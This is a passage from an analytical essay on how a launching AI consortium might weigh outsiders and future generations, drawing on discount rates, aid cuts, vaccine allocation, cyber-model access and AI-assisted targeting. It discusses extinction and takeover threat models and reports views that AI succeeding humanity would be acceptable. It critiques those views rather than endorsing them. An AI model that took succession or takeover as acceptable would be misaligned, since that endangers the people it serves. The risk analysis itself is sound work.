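President Trump revoked the 2023 Circular soon after returning to office and restored the 2003 version, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer had a uniform estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases. He said agencies should consider emissions only where a law plainly requires it, and should count only the effects within the United States unless the law demands more. Even then, they should not put a money value on those effects, because Clark considered the estimates too uncertain.

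On 12 February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and repealed all the vehicle emission standards based on it (Tsai 2026, *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*).

These later decisions are only limited evidence about how agencies treat foreigners, because agencies now also leave out the harm carbon dioxide does to Americans. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* points out that the EPA also ignored the local air pollution that dirtier vehicles would cause, nearly all of which Americans would breathe. The first Trump administration's $7 figure is better evidence, because the official method still counted American losses in full but gave foreign losses no weight.

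The American value fell from $190 to nothing in about a year and a half. A consortium's work might take decades, and outsiders could hardly rely on a standard that changes with each election.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's rule is more stable but just as narrow. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow when they assess significant spending, defines society as all residents of the United Kingdom. Analysts can include some people abroad, such as soldiers posted overseas, and for aid projects they count costs and benefits in the recipient country.

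Analysts also stop counting after a fixed period. They look 60 years ahead for a railway or a new building, but the standard period for regulations is 10 years. Departments can agree a longer period with the Treasury for projects such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage. Without such an agreement, an official assessing a rule on AI safety would give no weight to a disaster in year 11, whatever the discount rate.

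Yet Britain puts a high price on carbon. Since 2009 the government has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting climate targets rather than on estimates of the damage emissions do. A 2021 update set the central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, well above the Biden administration's $190. A binding target can therefore protect foreigners even when the official method doesn't count them. A treaty limit on the risk from launching an AI system could do something similar.

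Germany, another of MacAskill's proposed founders, has an official estimate that gives more weight to both foreigners and future people. Its environment agency, which advises the federal government, counts damage worldwide. For 2024 it recommended €300 a tonne if planners favour the present by 1% a year, and €880 if they weigh all generations equally. Ministries don't have to follow this advice in every decision, so the estimate is better evidence of the agency's view than of German policy.

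### A death in a hundred years

At a discount rate of 2%, a death 100 years from now counts as about 1/7 of a death today, because 1.02<sup>100</sup> is about 7.2. At 3% it counts as 1/19, and at 7% as 1/868. The 7% in the 2003 Circular comes from the average return on private investment before tax. It reflects what the money could earn in other uses, and nobody chose it as a judgement of how much people in the next century matter.

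Britain's long-standing discount rate of 3.5% has three parts, which a UK government policy paper writes as δ + L + μg. The first, δ, is plain impatience, which the Treasury set at 0.5%. L adds 1% for catastrophes and other large risks that analysts don't usually include in their calculations. The last term, μg, reflects growth, since an extra pound means less to richer people. In it, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ is the same measure as Jones's γ. With g at 2% and μ at 1, this term adds 2 percentage points.

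The Treasury removed the growth term for effects on health and life, leaving a rate of 1.5%, because a year of life, unlike extra money, isn't worth less to someone who is rich. Hayden Holmes, in the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, adds that people can't save or trade health the way they can money. Many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. But that preference is about their own lives and doesn't settle how to compare the lives of different generations.

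The allowance for catastrophe creates a problem for any project that could cause one. The reasoning is that society should consume more now if disaster may strike later. But a consortium can influence the chance of disaster. If the consortium discounted the future because AI might destroy it, then the more dangerous its own system was, the less the future would count in deciding whether to launch it.

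In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend still adding one percentage point to the discount rate for standard projects, but justifying it by the risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy. For projects that protect society from disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend deducting half a point, because these projects help most when people are worst off. Their rate would start at 1.5%, compared with 3% for standard projects. Precautions against an AI catastrophe seem to fit the same description.

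Both rates would decline over time, as British rates have since 2003, mainly because growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At 1%, a death in 100 years counts as 1/2.7 of a death today, and at 7% it counts for almost nothing. The average of these two weights is about 1/5, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%, even though the two rates average 4%. Over longer periods, the equivalent constant rate gets closer to 1%. Using British data on consumption from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom estimate that this uncertainty should lower the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

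In autumn 2026 the Treasury cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026). The table applies official and recommended rates to one death a century from now.

| Discount rate | A death in 100 years counts as |
|---|---|
| 7% (US, 2003 Circular) | 1/868 |
| 3.5%, falling to 2.5% (UK until October 2026) | 1/20 |
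| 3% (US, 2003 Circular) | 1/19 |
| 3%, falling to 2.25% (recommended for standard UK projects) | 1/13 |
| 2% (US, 2023 Circular) | 1/7 |
| 1.5% (UK, health and life, February 2026) | 1/4 |
| 1.5%, falling to 0.75% (recommended for UK disaster protection) | 1/3 |

These fractions assume that the value of preventing a death stays the same over time. If it rises with incomes, as economists usually assume, future deaths count for more. Freeman and Groom want departments to convert health into money before discounting it, and suggest that assuming the value of health grows by 2% a year could be an acceptable default. Under their standard schedule, a death in 100 years would then count for more than half as much as a death today.

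Even a modest discount rate sharply reduces the weight given to humanity's long-term future. At a constant 3%, all future years together count as much as about 33 years today, and those more than a century away contribute less than two of the 33. The previous section's planner, who weighed 10,000 years equally, would lose at most 0.3% of the future by delaying AI for 30 years. At a 3% discount rate, the same delay would reduce the value of everything that follows the launch by 59%. A consortium that followed standard official practice would therefore choose a launch date much closer to the one that suits people alive today.

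### The weight implied by foreign aid

Aid budgets offer another way to estimate how much governments value foreigners. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. With log utility (γ = 1), an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone who lives on $800 a year. If a government declines to send that person a dollar when all of it would arrive, it values their wellbeing at less than 1/50 of an American's. If only half would arrive, the limit is 1/25. With γ = 2, the two limits are 1/2,500 and 1/1,250.

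Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005), in *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*, made a much fuller calculation of this kind using the theory of optimal taxation. They found that the low level of American aid implied a weight of about 1/2,000 on the wellbeing of people in the poorest countries. They also suggested that aid may be low because donors expect much of the money to be wasted. Such figures are sensitive to γ, as the simple example shows, so 1/2,000 is best taken as a sign that the weight is small.

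Governments do apply this reasoning at home. Freeman and Groom recommend a value of 1.25 for the British equivalent of γ, which gives a person with half another's income about 2.4 times the weight. Applied across borders, the same formula would give the person on $800 a year about 130 times the weight of the average American. But most foreigners have no standing in British appraisals, so the formula isn't applied to them.

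### Vaccines and the aid cuts

Covid-19 vaccine allocation shows how governments chose when lives were directly at stake. By 19 April 2021, every American adult could get a vaccine, while most older people in poor countries had no prospect of one. By the end of 2021, more than seven in ten people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

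Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* that vaccines would have saved more than twice as many lives in low-income countries if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. Moore and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Retrospectively Modeling the Effects of Increased Global Vaccine Sharing* that fuller sharing could have prevented 1.3 million deaths by that date.

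The ages of the people vaccinated suggest roughly how much governments valued foreign lives. Early in the pandemic, Levin and colleagues (2020) estimated that infection killed about 0.01% of 25-year-olds and 1.4% of 65-year-olds. A dose was therefore about 140 times as likely to save the life of a 65-year-old abroad as that of a 25-year-old at home. The younger person had perhaps four times as many years left to live, so the dose would save about 35 times as many expected years of life abroad. Giving it to the younger person suggests that a government valued a year of foreign life at less than about 1/35 of a year of life at home.

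But vaccinating the young also slowed the spread of the virus and let schools and businesses reopen, so the true limit could be considerably higher. Rich countries eventually gave away many doses, including several hundred million from the United States. They sent most of these abroad after offering vaccines to people at home, which suggests that they gave foreigners low priority but were not completely indifferent to them.

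In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes. *Evaluating the Impact of Two Decades of USAID Interventions* (Cavalcanti et al., 2025) compared death rates in countries that had received different amounts of American aid. It projected that an 83% cut would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8 million to 20 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

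USAID managed about $35 billion in 2024. If the cuts saved 83% of that each year for six years, they would save about $174 billion in total, or $12,000 for each death. If an American life is valued at $10 million, about 800 times as much, the decision implies a weight on foreign lives of less than about 1/800.

The projection may well be too high, because countries that received more aid also differed in other ways, and other donors or local governments might replace some of the money. If the true number of deaths were a tenth as large, the limit would be 1/80. The figure is also an average, a weakness it shares with the estimate for asteroid spending, and some programmes saved lives far more cheaply than others. And it holds only if the officials who made the cuts believed such projections. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied to Congress in May 2025 that the cuts were causing deaths.

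The same country had paid for these programmes until the cuts, so the weight it implicitly gave to foreign lives fell with a change of government, much as the value of carbon did. Britain also announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

### What people say about future lives

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) asked roughly 3,000 American households to choose between two government programmes that cost the same. One would save people from pollution this year and the other would save a larger number in the future. The researchers varied the number of lives saved and the delay, which ranged from 5 to 100 years.

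The median survey respondent judged saving one person today to be as good as saving six people in 25 years or about 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 7% a year over 25 years and just under 4% a year over a century, so ordinary people's rates seem to decline with time, as the British ones do. The median respondent gave a life 100 years from now less weight than it would have at a constant rate of 3%.

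However, many who preferred to save lives now explained that society would find other ways to save the people at risk later, so they doubted that the future deaths would happen. This doubt is reasonable for pollution but makes little sense for extinction, which no later generation could reverse.

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, found that the weight people give future lives also depends heavily on how the question is worded. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most called them equally bad. Surveys therefore support anything from 1/45 to equal weight for a life a century away, and none of the respondents had to give anything up to act on their answers.

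### From budgets to a launch decision

Failing to help people is different from harming them, and many people think a government may leave foreigners poor but may not poison them. Giving foreigners little aid or few vaccines is a failure to help. A consortium that launched a dangerous system would be imposing a risk, so its members might give outsiders much more weight than their aid budgets imply.

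There is some evidence of this for future people. In 2008 the EPA limited radiation from a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. People living nearby could receive no more than 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and no more than 100 millirem a year from then until a million years had passed. Someone living there in the year 9000 would have the same protection as someone living there now, whereas a 3% discount rate would give that person almost no weight. However, the rule protects whoever lives near the site, and it cost the present generation relatively little.

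The evidence is less encouraging for foreigners. Carbon dioxide emissions harm other countries, but under both American and British rules, those countries' losses don't count by default. American law also allows companies to export pesticides that regulators have not approved for use at home, provided the foreign buyer acknowledges that they are unapproved. Britain and the rest of the European Union stopped farmers from using the weedkiller paraquat in 2007, but Syngenta kept making it in Huddersfield for export. The importing countries had agreed to the trade, even if their farm workers had not, whereas outsiders might never agree to a consortium's launch.

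Budgets also depend on more than how much moral weight voters give to foreign lives. Voters may think that other governments should look after their own people, or that aid ends up with corrupt officials. Neither belief would justify exposing people abroad to a new danger.

Leaders might not use cost-benefit analysis for the launch. The United States requires it for regulations, except those that concern military or foreign affairs. HM Treasury lists national security among the effects that analysts generally can't express in money, and tells departments not to choose projects by their ratio of benefits to costs alone. Freeman and Groom recommend a detailed analysis of welfare, rather than standard discount rates, for projects that could transform the economy or whose effects last more than 125 years. A launch of superintelligence would meet both conditions. That analysis could give future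 people more weight than standard discounting does, but the Treasury's definition of society would still leave out most foreigners.

The evidence supports a weight between about 1/45 and 1/3 for a life a century away, though future lives may get equal weight where a specific rule protects them. The range for foreigners is wider. Valuing lives in proportion to income gives a weight of about 1/7, because average income outside the nine founding states is roughly a seventh of the average inside them at market exchange rates. The next table applies different weights to the earlier example, in which members would gain 10 or lose 90 and outsiders would gain 10 or lose 910.

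| Weight on outsiders | Where it comes from | Consortium's acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default standing in the US and UK | 10% |
| 1/800 | USAID cuts, using the main projection | 9.9% |
| 1/35 | Vaccine doses for young adults | 8% |
| 1/7 | Lives valued in proportion to income | 5% |
| 1 | Equal weight | 2% |

The most likely weights lie between zero and 1/7, and government practice best supports the lower part of that range. Any weight below about 1/70 leaves the acceptable risk above 9%, so it matters little whether the aid figures imply 1/80 or 1/2,000. Outsiders would get substantial protection only if the consortium valued their lives at least as highly as the Biden administration did in its carbon estimates.

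## Which AI harms would fall mainly on countries outside?

Governments that give outsiders little weight might still protect them from harms that would also reach their own people. The table ranks four kinds of harm from most to least evenly shared.

| Harm to outsiders | What members would lose as well | What members could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Many lives | Nothing |
| Cyberattack | Damage through shared software and banks | A lead over foreign competitors |
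| Lost income from exported services | Some office jobs and a few export sales | Cheaper services and the AI's profits |
| Military and political domination | The cost of retaliation | Power over other countries |

The order is a judgement, and the evidence is much better for some rows than for others. Members have the most self-interest in preventing disease, which could probably kill the most people of the four harms, and the least in preventing harms from which they would profit.

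### Engineered disease

An AI system could help someone make a dangerous virus by explaining the practical laboratory steps that textbooks leave out. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested this kind of knowledge. Expert virologists answered about 22% of questions in their own specialisms correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly. The test measures the quality of the advice, and a novice might still fail to carry it out with real equipment.

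A contagious virus released anywhere would reach the consortium's members, but it would probably kill a smaller share of their people than of people elsewhere. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) compared death records from the 1918–20 influenza pandemic and found that the share of the population killed varied more than thirtyfold between countries and was generally higher in poorer ones. They estimated that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in the world of 2004, 96% of them in developing countries. Those countries had about four-fifths of the world's people, so a person there would have been five or six times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

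Covid-19 deaths were less unequal than those in 1918. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died than normal in 2020 and 2021, 15% of them in high-income countries, close to those countries' share of the world's population. Rich countries have many old people, whom Covid was far more likely to kill, and this offset much of the advantage of better hospitals. A virus equally dangerous at every age would probably follow the 1918 pattern more closely. Members would also get vaccines first, as they did during Covid.

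Even so, the 1918 comparison implies about 2.5 million deaths in rich countries. No government would regard that as someone else's problem, and members couldn't impose this risk on outsiders without bearing much of it themselves.

### Who got Mythos first

Early access to the consortium's AI would give members a bigger advantage in defending against cyberattacks. The closest precedent is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

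This group had 12 American technology companies at its centre, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, with about 40 other organisations around them, The Decoder reported. The British government was already running its own tests, and Anthropic expected to bring Mythos to British banks within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, were still asking for access so they could check their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)).

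No government in the European Union had access to the model when the euro area's finance ministers prepared to discuss it that spring. A senior EU official told The Next Web that governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have it to avoid distorting competition. His chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged European governments to ask the United States directly.

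The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, concerned that the company didn't have enough computing power to serve them without compromising the government's own access. Scarce computing power can therefore mean that outsiders get access last, even if nobody wishes them harm.

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission tried for weeks to get access to the model and failed, but that OpenAI agreed to share a similar one. Outsiders would not have that second option if a consortium had no serious rival.

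On 1 June, Anthropic was about to give Mythos to its first EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). Eleven days later, the US government blocked foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but cut off every customer to comply. The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*).

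A consortium would give more countries access. Germany and the Netherlands, two of MacAskill's nine founding countries, were among the governments without it that spring. India would still lack access.

### How far a cyberattack spreads

Outsiders benefit from many of insiders' repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, and anyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes, in any country. Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage with software that only one organisation uses, such as the decades-old systems of some European banks, because nobody else will test it for them.

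Keeping a model secret also protects outsiders only while it stays secret. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched when a group of hobbyists got into the model by guessing its web address, which a contractor's system had left reachable. Criminals with the same access could have searched foreign banks for weaknesses before the banks could do so themselves. The episode is good evidence about who gets protected first, but it doesn't establish that anyone was attacked because of the delay.

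Weak cyber defences can do serious harm to a small country. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the government declared a national emergency. But attacks also spread to rich countries. The 2017 WannaCry attack used a tool that criminals had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England because many computers had not been updated or were too old.

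Members also have more to lose from cyberattacks in one respect, because more of their hospitals, banks and factories depend on computers. Cyberattack therefore ranks as more uneven than disease only because early access can protect particular organisations so well.

### Exporting office work

Outsiders could lose income without any accident or attack. Suppose a call centre in Manila charges an American bank $15,000 a year for each agent, and all of that money stays in the Philippines. A company in a member country starts selling an AI system that does the same work for $3,000, of which $1,000 covers the cost of running it. The bank saves $12,000 and the AI's owners make $2,000, so members gain $14,000. If the agent finds another job that pays $5,000, the Philippines is $10,000 worse off. The world as a whole is $4,000 better off, so the change would pass a cost-benefit analysis that added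 up everyone's gains and losses.

The Philippine government could tax the call centre and its staff, but it can't tax the AI's owners. A tax on digital services sold in the Philippines wouldn't help either, because the customer is in America. Even rich countries find such taxes hard to keep. Canada, another of the proposed founders, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

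The amounts at stake are large for a few countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, around 8% of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people. Losing half that revenue would cost the country 4% of GDP before any laid-off workers found other jobs. India exported roughly $224 billion of technology and business services in the year to March 2025, and losing half would cost it about 3% of GDP.

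The members would bear very little of this loss through trade. If Filipinos had spent all of the lost $19 billion on goods from the nine founding states, those states would lose less than 0.04% of their combined income. The equity that MacAskill reserves for countries in good standing would replace the $19 billion only if the consortium earned about $18 trillion a year in profit. Members might bear more of the harm through migration, as people who had lost their jobs looked for work abroad, but members decide whom to admit.

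Studies by international organisations support the general pattern, though they do not model a consortium. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of jobs that AI could affect, for better or worse.

| Countries | Jobs exposed to AI | Exposed jobs that AI is more likely to replace, as a share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 33% |
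| Emerging economies | 40% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 18% |

By this measure, rich countries have the most jobs to lose. They are also better prepared to use the technology and own far more of it, so the losses and the profits would fall within the same tax system. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a later IMF paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimated that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, expects the AI market to reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's corporate research spending.

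These are projections, and the best evidence from a workplace is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved the most. But the assistant only suggested replies to human agents. The study didn't examine what happens to their jobs when an AI handles the whole call, which doesn't make the agent more productive.

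### What outsiders could gain

Cheap expertise is most valuable where experts are scarce. In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues without it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, so a health benefit is likely but unproven. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research.

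*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank study of secondary schools in Nigeria, found that six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. Pupils in the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional teaching time.

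Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small firms in Kenya an AI business adviser and found no average effect on their results. Firms that had been doing well improved by about 15%, but those that had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

Whole economies could gain more from AI than they lose. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If the Philippines got only a quarter of that, after about eight years the extra growth would make up for losing half of its outsourcing revenue. But the report also warns that countries without reliable electricity, internet access and skills would gain much less. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are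 online.

The people who gain may also be different from those who lose. A better-run clinic in another province doesn't compensate a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job, unless her government can tax those who gain to help her. But a consortium that shared its medical and teaching systems widely could leave most outsiders better off, even if it never paid them a dividend.

### Depending on someone else's AI

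Those benefits would also give members power over any country that relied on the benefits. A country whose clinics relied on the consortium's AI would find it hard to oppose the consortium on trade, borders or a UN vote. The June order is a small example of how fast access can disappear. Customers everywhere lost two models on the day one government issued it.

The Next Web described the American position on Mythos as restrictive about sharing the model abroad and permissive about the government's own use. It thought this position was coherent but delicate when applied to allies who would expect to be included. In a consortium, nine governments would have to agree before withholding access to put pressure on another country, which would make sudden cut-offs less likely. But if they did agree, that country would have no other source of access.

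Members lose nothing directly by dominating other countries in this way and may gain a great deal, so domination comes last in the table.

### The school in Minab

Military use is the clearest case so far of AI-assisted errors harming people in other countries, although AI's role is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Maven, a platform built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. That day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab.

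Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reported that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168. The weapon was a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States used in that war.

The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by late November. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, which comes from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database.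 The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Maven took in the old record and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some of its users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

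Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials said the database was wrong before Maven processed it, which supports Palantir's point. But a tool that speeds up decisions leaves less time to catch old mistakes, and Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

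In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission of independent experts reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding covered the Minab strike and another in the city of Lamerd. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

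Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school had been targeted intentionally, in the sense that American forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission called this reckless and "beyond mere negligence", but did not conclude that the forces knew they were attacking a school. The finding rests on the failure to check the target, so it holds whether the recommendation came from software or from a person.

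Similar errors happened long before AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later investigations blamed an overwhelmed crew. It also isn't clear that AI has made such errors rarer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so this comparison can't establish that it caused harm either.

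The people who made the error in Minab, whatever it was, were thousands of kilometres from those it killed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, and so don't get them.

The war has hurt the United States. Iran has continued to strike American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still use the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump has acknowledged that the conflict probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections. But this harm comes from the war as a whole, and it would probably have been much the same if the missiles had missed the school. Washington has not accepted responsibility for the strike and did not answer the UN mission's three letters.

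## Can decision-makers believe they have less to lose than everyone else?

Unlike the people who approved the Minab strike, who were in no danger from it, a consortium's leaders would be in danger from an extinction-level catastrophe. But this would restrain them only if they believed it, and several beliefs can make them think they have less to lose.

Each belief changes at least one term in the launch calculation: the probability of catastrophe (p), the loss if it happens (L) or the gain from a successful launch (B). The table starts with a leader who would gain 10 or lose 90, like the members in the earlier example. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

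| What the leader believes | Term it changes | Leader's acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of the beliefs below | – | 10% |
| The risk is negligible | Probability | 10%, but the leader thinks the actual risk is far lower |
| A shelter has an even chance of cutting the loss from 90 to 30 | Loss | 14% |
| AI successors would make up for half the loss | Loss | 18% |
| Only 15 years of life remain, and AI could add centuries | Loss and gain | 40%, by the timing rule |
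| An afterlife makes death a tenth as bad | Loss, and sometimes gain | 10% to 53% |

### Thinking the danger is close to zero

In October 2024, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A sole developer willing to accept at most a 10% risk would have reason to wait under either estimate. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). A developer with the same stakes who shared his view would launch at once.

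Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on training AI by trial and error, told a Shanghai conference on 11 September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated. He said people and organisations that benefit from the fear were stoking it (Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)).

Most researchers are less confident than LeCun. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control, and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one participant, Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. The survey is better evidence of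 how widely researchers disagree than of the size of the risk.

Field surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. They may worry less because they know less, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate afterwards was 70%, but most of the audience was probably already interested in the danger. A consortium could find respected scientists to support almost any estimate, so its choice of advisers might decide whether it launched.

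Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all mentioned fairly high risks while continuing to build AI. This is weak evidence of how a developer with no rival would behave, because the three men are competing with one another, and Tan's model shows why a racer might continue even when it expects to lose by doing so.

### A bunker in the hills

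In 2016 Altman listed guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, among his preparations for disaster. He was preparing for an attack by AI, among other threats, according to a second-hand account by Skinner (2025). But when an interviewer asked in October 2023 whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures" and added that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong" (Business Insider).

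In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." It is unclear whom he meant by "we", according to the BBC. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, so the remark isn't evidence that he expected anyone to survive a hostile AI.

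A shelter is more useful against a war or an engineered virus than against a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone and could look for survivors, so it mainly reduces its occupants' losses in catastrophes short of extinction. This matters for governments as well as billionaires, since several states built bunkers for their leaders during the Cold War.

Musk has described his rocket company, SpaceX, as "life insurance for life as we know it" (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A self-sufficient settlement on another planet would do little to protect a leader who stayed on Earth. It would reduce the loss for someone who wanted humanity to continue, but no such settlement exists, and a superintelligence might be able to reach one.

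### Pride in humanity's successors

Sutton has given another reason to fear AI less. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He reasoned that no organisation controls what humanity as a whole does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said that people could choose to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them. In February 2026 he called AI the universe's inevitable next step, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*).

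This view can make the loss seem smaller in two ways. If AI successors have value of their own, less is lost when humanity disappears. And if they will take over whatever anyone does, refusing to launch only delays the loss. But the claim that they will inevitably take over depends on Sutton's first step, and a consortium with no serious rival would weaken that step because it could choose to stop.

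Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out badly and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. He didn't say that human extinction would be acceptable, and a launch that killed billions of people who had never agreed to it would not be voluntary change.

A harsher version of the view comes from Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Musk said that during a dispute in 2015, he asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that it would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist" (Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). The testimony doesn't establish what Page believes. Musk was recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier, and he had an interest in how the story sounded, since he was suing one AI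 company and acknowledged in court that his own was for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)).

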